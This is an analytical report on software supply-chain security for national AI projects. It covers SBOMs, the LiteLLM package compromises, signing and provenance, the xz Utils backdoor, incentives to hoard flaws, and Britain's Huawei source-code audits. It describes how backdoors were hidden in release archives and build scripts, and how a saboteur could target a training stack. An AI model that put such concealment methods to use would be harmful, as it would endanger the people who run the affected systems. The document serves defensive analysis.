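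Congress has addressed AI separately, in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems the department acquires and impose it on contractors. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The framework must deal with supply-chain risks and tampering, and the most capable systems must get protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Section 1513 does not mention SBOMs, but the security company ReversingLabs quotes another passage of the act under which SBOM rules should also apply to the department's AI.

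By contrast, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, covering at least the direct dependencies. This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, while the requirement to report actively exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM. The act also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, so it might not cover a national AI project's own code.

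### What an entry contains

The security company Chainguard sells a container image of LiteLLM, the gateway package that attackers poisoned twice in 2026. The public SBOM on its page for the image, Chainguard's *litellm*, lists 454 packages by type, name and version. One is aiohttp 3.13.4, a Python library for sending and receiving web requests. A fuller entry for it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use to a defender |
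|---|---|---|
| Component name | aiohttp | Finding every copy after someone discloses a flaw |
| Version | 3.13.4 | Telling whether a copy predates the fix |
| Producer | aio-libs | Knowing whom to ask about a problem |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/aiohttp@3.13.4 | Searching vulnerability databases automatically |
| Hash and its algorithm | SHA-256, then 64 hexadecimal digits | Checking that the installed file is the listed one |
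| Dependency relationship | Needs aiosignal 1.4.0, among others | Tracing how a package got in and what relies on it |

CISA and 17 partner agencies added hashes in July 2026, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has 17 data fields, up from the original seven. The new fields also include the component's licence, the list-maker's signature, and whether the list-maker worked from source code or from the finished program. The minimum now covers transitive dependencies as well, whereas the 2021 version covered only top-level ones. List-makers must also distinguish between information they do not have and information they are withholding.

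The American standard became much stricter six months after OMB told agencies that they did not have to ask for SBOMs. The new elements do not themselves create a legal requirement.

### Parts that the lists miss

Many SBOM generators read the files in which a project declares its dependencies and try to work out what an installer would fetch. *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (Sheng Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that four popular generators, run on 7,876 open-source projects, gave inconsistent results and often left out dependencies. It also shows that an attacker could hide a package from the list by writing declarations that the installer would follow but a generator would misread.

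Accurate lists are hard to generate for Python projects because Python has several ways of declaring dependencies, and a declaration may allow a range of versions. In *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, Giacomo Benedetti and colleagues (2024) fed generated lists into vulnerability scanners and found that errors in the lists caused the scanners to miss flaws and raise false alarms. They then built a generator that resolves dependencies as pip does. It raised average precision (the share of listed packages that are really there) and recall (the share of real packages that are listed) by 60% over the best existing tools, which means those tools were doing badly.

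A generator with 95% recall, an invented and generous figure, would omit about 23 of the 454 packages in an image. A search of its list for a flaw in any of those 23 would wrongly find nothing.

Compiled code causes a different gap, because a Python package can contain C libraries that its declared dependencies do not mention. For example, aiohttp includes llhttp, which interprets incoming web requests. In 2023 a flaw in llhttp made aiohttp vulnerable, but a list of declared Python dependencies would not have included llhttp. Since 2025 Python's packaging standards have let developers put an SBOM for bundled libraries inside the package. This is optional, and older packages have none.

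PyTorch's standard Linux package installs CUDA libraries such as cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL as separate packages from NVIDIA, so a generator can list each with its version. Most of this code is closed, however, and unless NVIDIA discloses what it built in, outsiders have no reliable list against which to measure a generator's accuracy. A scan of the Python environment also misses the GPU driver and firmware, which are outside it.

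CISA is more optimistic. It dropped a 2021 provision on tolerating mistakes, on the grounds that SBOM data had improved enough for recipients to expect it to be accurate. Tools may well have improved since the 2024 studies. But CISA also says that checking accuracy and completeness is outside the scope of its minimum elements, and suggests that recipients use other tools to look for components missing from an SBOM.

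Unlike an ordinary customer, a national project controls the machines, so it can record the packages and files actually installed, with their hashes, instead of inferring them from declarations. This removes the guesswork about versions, though it doesn't show what closed libraries contain.

### What each signature proves

Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that an attacker who can replace both a file and an unprotected record of its hash can make the two match. Signing the record prevents this unless the attacker also controls the signer, but it does not show that the record is current. Dhekne tested a replay, in which an old but valid record replaces a newer one, and confirmed that the check could not detect it. Similarly, an old software release with a known flaw can still have a valid signature.

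Developers used to sign software with secret keys they had to guard for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, instead issues certificates that last about ten minutes. To get one, a developer proves control of an account, or an automated release workflow identifies itself through a host such as GitHub. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the account or workflow at the time signed that exact file.

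in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, covers the whole path from source code to release. The project's owner signs a plan of the steps and of the keys allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of what went in and what came out. Anyone can then check that the right parties did the work and that no file changed between steps. This is the check most relevant to SolarWinds, whose source code and build input differed by a file, although malware on the build machine might also have falsified the hashes that the machine reported.

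Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") grades provenance, the record of where, from what source and by what process a file was built. At build level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own scripts, so that a malicious script cannot forge the record. Even at level 3, provenance is evidence of how a file was built, not of whether its source code was harmless. A separate set of levels for source code grades how a project controls changes, up to review by two people.

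All these signatures depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, without naming the algorithms.

### Checking the October LiteLLM release

LiteLLM already used one of these tools when attackers took over its release process in October 2026. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, reports that the project was signing its container images with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the malicious release's signature and origin looked correct. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of that release.

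LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* advises users to trust the old key only on images published before the malicious one, so users now have to check the date as well as the signature. For newer images that LiteLLM signs without a permanent key, the guide recommends a command that checks that the signer was the workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. This check wouldn't stop a repeat of the October attack, in which the intruders pointed that repository at their look-alike source.

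After March, LiteLLM had also planned to add SLSA provenance. If the October release had carried it, whether a check rejected the release would have depended on which repository the provenance record named. A record that named the source of the fetched code would have contained "Berri-AI/litellm". A program comparing this with the expected name would have rejected the release, though a person might have overlooked the hyphen. But GitHub's standard provenance names the repository that runs the workflow. That was LiteLLM's genuine release repository, so a check of that name would have passed.

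A project that relies on provenance should therefore require the build to use code from an exact repository and commit, and have a program check that it did. The attackers could still have passed this check by using the owner's stolen token to put their code in the genuine repository, though at more risk of someone noticing. An in-toto plan that required a maintainer to sign the source with a key kept off GitHub would have been harder to get around, because the attackers would have needed more than stolen GitHub tokens.

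Comparing a release's files with the public code exposed tampering without any provenance records. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep used hashes to compare every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code. Five files had changed. Four had a harmless extra line that genuine releases also had. The fifth change was a single line in the build settings that copied a folder of malware into the finished packages. The folder was missing from the source archive, and neither it nor the line appeared in any public commit.

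The comparison also shows why such a check is awkward to automate. The archive matched a later commit than the one LiteLLM had labelled as version 1.107.0, and the labelled commit contained the version number 1.108.0. A rule requiring each release to match its labelled source exactly would have caught the attack, but the extra lines alone would have made it reject legitimate LiteLLM releases too. A national project could demand cleaner releases from a few important suppliers. For hundreds of volunteer-run packages, it would have to build from source itself or have someone examine the differences.

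### Finding a flaw and finding a saboteur

The strongest argument for SBOMs is that they speed up the search for affected systems. A department with a complete, current list for every machine could have found its copies of Log4j in hours. CISA argues that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to a newly disclosed flaw, though it does not quantify the gain. Teams whose lists don't contain the component can also get on with other work. CISA's claim is plausible for any component that the lists capture, and there is plenty of room to improve on 33,000 hours.

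If someone exposed a backdoor in a numerical library, an AI project that had kept a dated software list for every training run could also work out which runs had used the bad version and which saved weights were suspect. Without those lists, it might have to distrust everything it had trained since it first used the library.

Using an SBOM this way depends on someone else finding the problem first. An SBOM for the poisoned LiteLLM would have given the right name, producer and version, and the correct hash of a malicious file. One for Orion, the product compromised in the attack that prompted the executive order, would have listed the code as SolarWinds' own without revealing the backdoor. Critics are right that a list of parts does not make the parts safe, and CISA itself describes SBOMs as a necessary step that will not resolve every supply-chain concern.

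The lists can also help an attacker who obtains them. The makers of fast16 had to know which versions of the simulation programs their victims ran. A saboteur with a stolen SBOM would know the exact version of each library in an entire training stack and could test an attack against it. CISA's guidance lets organisations restrict who receives an SBOM, and a national project would have good reason to limit access to its own.

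## The xz Utils backdoor and code that rivals share

The person who put a backdoor in xz Utils had permission to publish the project's releases. Lasse Collin, a Finnish volunteer who maintained the project alone in his spare time, had granted it. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools, and many other programs load its library, liblzma. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular Linux distributions, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

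### A helpful stranger

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch on 29 October 2021, and more followed. In the spring of 2022 two other strangers, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the mailing list that patches were waiting too long and said Collin should hand the project on. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Three weeks later he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs these exchanges, notes that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker had probably invented the complainers.

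By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In 2023 Tan published releases and redirected reports from Google's automated bug-finding service to Tan's address. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found that Tan contributed more documentation and translations than program code. Such work is easy and attracts little scrutiny, but it builds a reputation. Only eight of Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of reputation easier to build, which seems likely.

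### An archive that did not match the repository

On 23 February 2024 Tan added binary test files to the public repository. They held the backdoor in disguised form but did nothing by themselves. They raised no suspicion, because a compression library has to be tested on damaged files and nobody can read such files as source code. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as an archive, with a build script containing lines that extracted the backdoor and put it into liblzma. The repository lacked those lines, so anyone who built xz from it got a clean library.

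Comparing the archive with the repository, as SafeDep later did for LiteLLM, would have revealed the malicious script. It would also have turned up several harmless scripts that someone would have had to read.

The script acted only on Linux machines with Intel-type processors, and only when they were building a package for Debian, Red Hat or a related distribution. A developer who compiled xz by hand to investigate it would have seen nothing wrong. The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and others modify it to work with systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux. The modified OpenSSH loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded liblzma. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check logins, so that anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the machine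 without logging in.

An unrelated change to systemd nearly stopped the attack. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of an effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project's developers accepted the change on 5 March. Meanwhile, Tan pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new version of xz, and another apparently invented person pressed Debian.

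Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the backdoor was slow to search memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he first suspected Debian's package, then found the fault upstream. He published his warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of the distributions. Przymus and Durieux think Tan had timed it for a Red Hat release due at the end of April.

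Freund's discovery is weak evidence that the open-source community catches malicious code. A backdoor that caused no noticeable delay could well have reached the stable releases that companies run on their servers. But because the code was public, an outsider was able to trace a half-second delay to its cause within weeks, which would have been much harder with closed software.

The clean-up took far more work than the eight commits. Debian shut down its build machines and rebuilt them. Red Hat reinstalled all its own machines that ran an affected version of Fedora. Collin had to recheck almost three years of Tan's work.

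### Who writes the code that both sides run

The Linux kernel has its own copy of xz's decompression code, and nine days before Freund's warning, Collin proposed listing Tan as its co-maintainer. There is no sign that Collin knew of the attack.

American and Chinese AI projects both run Linux, and most also use PyTorch. For *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 open language models and found PyTorch in more than three quarters. Their search included Chinese models such as Qwen. Meta started PyTorch, OpenAI started Triton, and vLLM, a program for running trained models efficiently, came from the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese companies also help develop this software. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a top-tier member in 2023 and works on an add-on that lets vLLM run on its AI chips.

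The clearest figures on who writes shared code are for Linux. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the version released in February 2026. The table gives the shares of six groups. A sign-off here means a maintainer accepted someone else's patch.

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of maintainers' sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
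| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| NVIDIA | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Huawei | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Huawei is the only mainland Chinese company among the most active employers that Corbet lists. It used to contribute much more, and according to It's FOSS, it wrote 8.9% of the changes in Linux 5.10, released in December 2020, which was more than Intel. American companies now write far more of the kernel than Chinese ones, and they have even more control over which changes are accepted, because they employ so many of the maintainers.

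These shares don't measure how easily a state could plant a backdoor. Many Chinese engineers work for American companies. Tan claimed no employer, and an intelligence officer would be more likely to appear in the "unknown" row, which is more than five times the size of Huawei's.

Maintainers also have to judge more contributors they don't know. Linux 6.19 had 333 first-time contributors. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, had 807 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage and smarter scheduling*). A short record is not a warning sign, since 36% of the newcomers to the 5.x versions contributed to only one release.

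Still, the kernel is probably a harder target than xz was. A patch usually goes through a maintainer whom a company pays to read it, and 56% of the changes in version 6.19 also named a reviewer. But a saboteur can choose the weakest project in the stack, and *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the xz attack, argues that money goes to large, visible projects and misses many small ones that everything also depends on.

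### A backdoor that only its author can use

A flaw in Linux that anyone could exploit would also endanger the servers of the state that planted it. The xz attacker avoided this risk by building a backdoor that only the holder of a private key could use. Such a backdoor works for spying on servers that accept outside connections, but it is much less useful against a training cluster that accepts none, because the attacker has no way to present the key. Sabotaging that cluster would need a trigger that recognises the target by itself, as Stuxnet's did.

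Such a trigger is harder to design when rival projects train similar models with the same libraries on the same chips. If China's projects move to Huawei's chips and frameworks, the two sides will share less code, and an American saboteur could attack the part that only Chinese projects run without endangering American ones. A Chinese saboteur could likewise attack NVIDIA's part of the stack without endangering Chinese projects. Separate stacks would therefore remove a restraint on sabotage, though saboteurs would also be somewhat less familiar with their targets.

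### Reporting a flaw, hoarding it or fixing it privately

Most flaws in shared code are accidental. A state that finds one can report it to the maintainers, which protects both the state and its rivals once they update. It can keep the flaw secret for a future attack and leave its own systems exposed. It can also fix its own copy and tell nobody.

Let *G* be the state's gain from using the flaw against its rival and *p* the chance that it ever does so successfully. Let *L* be its loss if the rival uses the flaw first, *q* the chance of that, and *u* the cost of maintaining a private fix. Reporting the flaw has a payoff of zero. The last two columns use invented values of 10 for *G* and *L*, 0.2 for *q* and 1 for *u*.

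| Choice | Own project | Rival's project | Payoff | Likely attacker (*p* = 0.5) | Unlikely attacker (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Safe once updated | Safe once updated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hoard | Exposed | Exposed | *pG* − *qL* | 3 | −1.5 |
| Fix privately | Safe | Exposed | *pG* − *u* | 4 | −0.5 |

A state does best by quietly fixing its own copy if it seriously expects to attack, and by reporting the flaw if it doesn't. If two states both expect to attack and each keeps a different flaw secret, each gains 4 from its own secret and loses 5 (*pL*) to the other's. Both end up at −1, when both would have got 0 by reporting. Neither gains by reporting alone, since it would give up its 4 and still lose the 5. Shared code is a commons in that everyone benefits from repairs, but each rival has a reason to withhold some.

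The result depends heavily on the table covering only the AI project. The country's banks and hospitals run the same Linux, and a private fix for the project leaves them exposed. A government that also counted their losses would report more often.

The value of *q* is also a guess. AI audits, such as those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, probably raise it, because two states that run similar models over the same public code will tend to find the same flaws. At a *q* of 0.6, hoarding has a payoff of −1 even for the likely attacker. The private fix still has a payoff of 4 if *p* is unchanged, but *p* should fall as *q* rises, because a flaw that many people can find will not stay secret for long.

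Knowledge of a flaw can also leak. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and a month later North Korean hackers used the tool in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

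Whoever finds a flaw does not always decide who learns of it. When the United States government finds flaws, a panel of agencies decides which ones to disclose. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. When an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw that autumn, he told the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly.

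Hoarded flaws are hard to use for the kind of deterrence that MAIM's proponents have in mind. Bahrami and colleagues point out that revealing a cyber capability to deter a rival also lets the rival patch against it. If the state keeps the flaw secret, deterrence depends on the rival believing in a threat it cannot inspect.

### What a private fix costs to keep

A private fix creates a *fork*, a separate version of the code that no longer matches upstream. Whenever a later upstream release changes the lines around the fix, an engineer has to adapt the fix. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 commits in the two weeks since version 7.3 came out.

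Suppose a project keeps 50 private patches, and at each release a tenth of them need three days of rework apiece. That is 15 days of work every nine or ten weeks, which any serious project could manage. With 5,000 patches it is 1,500 days, or more than 30 engineers working full time. These figures are all invented, but the work does grow as the project's kernel diverges from upstream, so a handful of secret fixes is much easier to maintain than a truly separate kernel.

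Even after a patch merges cleanly into the new code, it may no longer protect anything, because upstream has moved the vulnerable step elsewhere. The fork therefore needs its own tests, written by people who know about the secret flaw. A thief who obtained the fork could also compare it with the public version and find every flaw the state had kept secret.

### Sorting developers by country

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, removed about a dozen people from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Most had Russian email addresses. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the removal and refused to reverse it. James Bottomley, another senior developer, then explained that the legal advice was that people whose employers were under US sanctions could not stay on the list. Nobody had said at the time of the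 removal that the rule was based on employer rather than nationality. Huawei is under export controls rather than those sanctions, and its maintainers still signed off 233 patches in Linux 6.19.

The removal, whose stated purpose was legal, did little for security. The developers' existing code stayed in the kernel. The developers lost their formal role in reviewing new changes, which left some drivers without the person who knew them best.

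*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 meeting at which 12 people from six US government agencies discussed going further. Participants saw growing foreign influence in open source. They said that some organisations already check the identity of every maintainer, and that the authorities could ban a piece of software if they found improper influence. Others at the meeting objected that open source does not rely on identity, because people earn trust through their record and anyone can see how the code was developed. They were willing to treat the countries associated with a project's maintainers as one risk factor among several.

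In 2025 the security company Hunted Labs drew attention to two packages with Russian maintainers, easyjson and fast-glob. Developers at the internet group VK maintained easyjson, which was an indirect dependency of Kubernetes, a system that many AI companies use to run jobs across their servers. The only maintainer of fast-glob, a file-searching tool in more than 30 Defense Department projects, lived in Russia and worked for Yandex. Hunted Labs reported no malicious code in either package.

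These developers can be a concern even if they are honest, because a government can put pressure on people who live under its laws. China's National Intelligence Law, for instance, obliges citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. The concern is greatest for a package like fast-glob, where nobody else has to approve a change.

Nationality, however, is a poor filter against spies. "Jia Tan" looks like a Chinese name, and most of Tan's commits carried China's time zone, but a few carried Eastern Europe's. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. If Chinese and Russian contributors were banned, the next attacker could use a Norwegian name. Checking identity documents would stop a lone fraudster, but an intelligence service can supply real documents, recruit a citizen of a friendly country or steal a trusted developer's account.

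A ban would also deprive the project of reviewers. The American government learned of the Log4j flaw, which threatened its systems, because a Chinese engineer had read the code and reported what he found. His report is the best argument against splitting open source by country, though it would be stronger if Chinese law still left such engineers free to tell the software's maintainers first.

China has its own reasons to want separation. Microsoft owns GitHub, which in 2019 restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. The following year China's industry ministry chose a group led by the operator of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, to build a national alternative. Gitee keeps copies of many foreign projects, so Chinese developers could keep working if GitHub shut them out. In May 2022 Gitee closed its public repositories until staff had reviewed them. Developers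 widely saw this as censorship, and checking for forbidden content is very different from checking for hidden flaws.

Someone at the agencies' meeting also argued, more bluntly, that hardly anyone reads open-source code, so a user must examine either who commits it or what they commit. For a national AI project, examining the code is the better use of money wherever a package is small enough to read. The project could pay a second reader for each small package in its stack that has only one maintainer, as xz Utils did until after the attack, whatever country that maintainer lives in.

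## Britain's Huawei inspection centre and the size of a source-code audit

Paying someone to read a small package before installing it is cheap, but Britain tried to review the products of an entire company. From 2010, a team of security-cleared engineers examined the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, for the British government. It is the best-documented case of a state auditing code it does not own. The team was skilled and found hundreds of flaws a year, but the officials supervising it became less confident in the equipment over time.

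### The centre at Banbury

Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, which looks like a conflict of interest. To limit this, staff needed the same clearance as intelligence services staff, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the final decision on which products the centre examined. After a parliamentary committee reviewed the arrangement, the government's National Security Adviser recommended a supervisory board, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. The head of the NCSC chaired the board from 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

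The figures below on the centre's growth come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's annual reports published in 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, each of which covers the previous year's work.

| Year of work | Staff at year's end | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Board's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 | 14 | None | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | One below target | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
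| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The board said the centre's 2018 budget was 160% of the previous year's, partly because the centre was moving to a new building, but it did not give the amount in pounds. Using an invented figure of £150,000 a year per employee, including overheads, 39 people would have cost about £6 million a year.

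The centre had more trouble finding staff than money. Security clearance usually took six months, and three recruits failed it in 2017 after they had started work. Six people resigned in 2019, at one point leaving 34 staff.

In 2019 the centre completed slightly more than one product evaluation per employee, as well as four studies of whole networks and several special reports. A base station's software can have millions of lines of code, so nobody read all of it. The staff used tools to scan everything, and the HCSEC Oversight Board thought the staff could not have analysed the equipment effectively without these tools.

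### Matching the source to the running program

Network equipment runs *binaries*, the machine code that compilers produce from source code. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the source learns little about the binary unless someone can show that the binary was compiled from that source. For example, the backdoor that SolarWinds shipped was not in its source code.

A build is *reproducible* if anyone using the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. To check a supplier's binary, a reviewer rebuilds the program from source with the same compiler and settings on a machine the supplier does not control. If the two binaries have the same hash, the supplier's build machine added nothing.

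Most software needs some work before it builds this way. A compiler may write the date into the binary, record the name of its working folder, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove each of these sources of variation. Debian volunteers have been doing this since 2013 and can now reproduce the great majority of its packages.

An independent rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor but not the one in xz Utils, because everyone who built a Debian package from the release archive would have got the same backdoor. Two builders who use the same tampered compiler will also produce matching builds.

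HCSEC aimed for a looser standard called *binary equivalence*, under which the two files may differ if someone can explain the differences. It first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not promise the complete code until December 2016 and finished delivering it the following year, so the centre had been reading an incomplete copy for about six years.

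HCSEC and Huawei worked on rebuilding four products from different parts of the company. Even with the whole source code, they could rebuild only one by early 2018, a broadband system, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's report that year. No British operator could install that version because it needed other software versions that the operators' networks did not have.

The causes were mundane. Huawei's build machines held old source code and leftovers from previous builds. Some of its tools were long out of support and gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each was a special project for Britain, and the NCSC did not expect Huawei to continue doing this. Huawei promised to provide binary equivalence for everything it sold to British operators from December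 2020.

A national AI project would be in a better position than Britain's operators when it uses open-source code. The operators ran binaries that Huawei supplied and supported, whereas the project can compile Linux and PyTorch itself. It still needs reproducible builds because its build machines are an obvious target. Two separate teams can then compile the same source and compare the results to catch tampering on either team's machines. The project cannot rebuild NVIDIA's closed libraries.

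### Seventy copies of one library

In 2018 HCSEC compared an older and a newer version of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. It looked in particular at OpenSSL, a free library for encrypted connections, which needs prompt updates because it handles data from untrusted sources. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies, from 14 releases. Developers had also pasted in fragments of OpenSSL, and Huawei had modified many of the library's files.

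The newer version had six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones, a large improvement. It still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Someone who searched for OpenSSL and stopped after finding an up-to-date copy would have missed them.

Each additional copy adds less reading than the first, because hashes can identify identical files and an auditor needs to read each distinct file only once. Modified copies add the most work. AI software also duplicates third-party code, though to a lesser degree. NumPy and SciPy, two of the most common Python packages for numerical work, each ship with their own copy of a matrix library, and PyTorch's source tree includes several dozen other projects.

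Different customers also had different code. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said the versions all belonged to one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this and could not rely on anyone else's analysis. An AI project that lets each research team choose its own package versions would create the same extra work for its reviewers.

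Some of the code was misleading. Much of this software was written in C, which has copying functions that can write past the end of the space set aside for the data. Huawei's rules required safe replacements that check the size. HCSEC found definitions elsewhere in the code that made a safe function's name call the unsafe function instead, so a reviewer who looked only at the line containing the call would have approved it. The NCSC suspected some developers of hiding bad practice instead of fixing it, and a saboteur could use the same trick.

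### Limited assurance, and the end of the arrangement

The board offered only "limited assurance" for two reasons. It could not trace the source code that HCSEC examined to the binaries in British networks, and Huawei's engineering was so poor that new products were likely to bring new flaws. The NCSC did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but it said that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. A hostile state would therefore have had little need to plant flaws of its own.

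Huawei replied in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that it took the concerns seriously, and it set aside an initial $2 billion to improve its software engineering. Huawei estimated that the work would take five years, which the NCSC considered a best case.

Repairs were slow even when everyone agreed on the problem. In September 2017 the NCSC learned that many of Huawei's circuit boards depended on an old operating system whose maker would soon stop supporting it. Work in the networks began eighteen months later. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards, and a year later a quarter of them were still in use and awaiting repair. Some boards lacked the memory for newer software, so engineers had to replace them on site.

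American sanctions then made the centre's work much harder. They delayed its purchases of testing equipment and forced Huawei to redesign products around different chips, which the centre would have needed more hardware specialists to assess. The NCSC advised that it might no longer be able to give sufficient assurance for some products. In July 2020, according to Land Mobile's *Government removes Huawei from UK 5G*, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027, more than seven years later.

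The board's 2021 report seems to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that the then culture secretary had decided to shelve the next one. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that in June 2024 the responsible department confirmed that the board had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The centre itself appears to have survived, since the separate company that took it over in 2020 was still filing papers in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*.

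The government has since shown more interest in powers to exclude suppliers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposed powers, adapted from the Huawei rules, that would let ministers order data centres and other critical businesses to stop using a supplier without publicly naming it. Exclusion works when a country can buy from someone else. Telecoms operators could replace Huawei with Nokia or Ericsson, but no rival company sells a drop-in replacement for the Linux kernel or PyTorch.

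### Counting the code in a training stack

Frontier developers do not publish full lists of the software they run, so any count is an estimate. Installing PyTorch's standard package for Linux also installs about 25 others, about 15 of which contain NVIDIA's libraries. With the researchers' other tools, a working environment has several hundred packages. Chainguard's LiteLLM image alone had 454.

The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025, after doubling in about ten years. The other figures in this table are rounded estimates and could easily be wrong by half. They include comments and blank lines but leave out all closed-source code.

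| Open part of the stack | Lines of source | Lines a training server might use | Lines added or changed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| LLVM, including its tests | 10 million | 3 million | 2 million |
| PyTorch | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Other packages, libraries and system tools | 15 million | 7 million | 2 million |
| Total | 68 million | 15 million | 10 million |

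Most of the kernel is irrelevant to any one machine, because it includes drivers for hardware that the machine does not have. The driver for AMD's graphics chips makes up more than a tenth of the kernel, and much of that driver is machine-generated tables. Android's developer documentation once put the kernel code that an average laptop uses at about 2 million lines, when the whole kernel had about 25 million.

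The rate of change is the weakest estimate. Corbet counted 14,344 changes in Linux 6.19, a pace of around 80,000 a year. LLVM takes in more than 30,000 changes a year and PyTorch more than 10,000. Linux 7.4 received 19,671 commits in two weeks, many of them with AI's help, which suggests that the table's figure for the kernel is already too low.

### Person-years for one reading

The time needed to read the code once is

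person-years = lines ÷ (lines reviewed per hour × hours per year).

Suppose the project discards the code it can most easily rule out, such as LLVM's tests and the drivers for other companies' graphics chips, and has 50 million lines left. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year covers 300,000 lines a year, so reading the stack once would take about 167 person-years.

Some evidence supports the rate of 200 lines an hour. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found in 2009 that individual reviews were effective at that speed or slower. But they studied engineers checking small programs they had written themselves on a training course, and someone new to the Linux kernel would surely need longer. The figure of 1,500 hours a year is also generous, because it requires six hours of close reading every working day. At three hours a day, the same audit takes 333 person-years.

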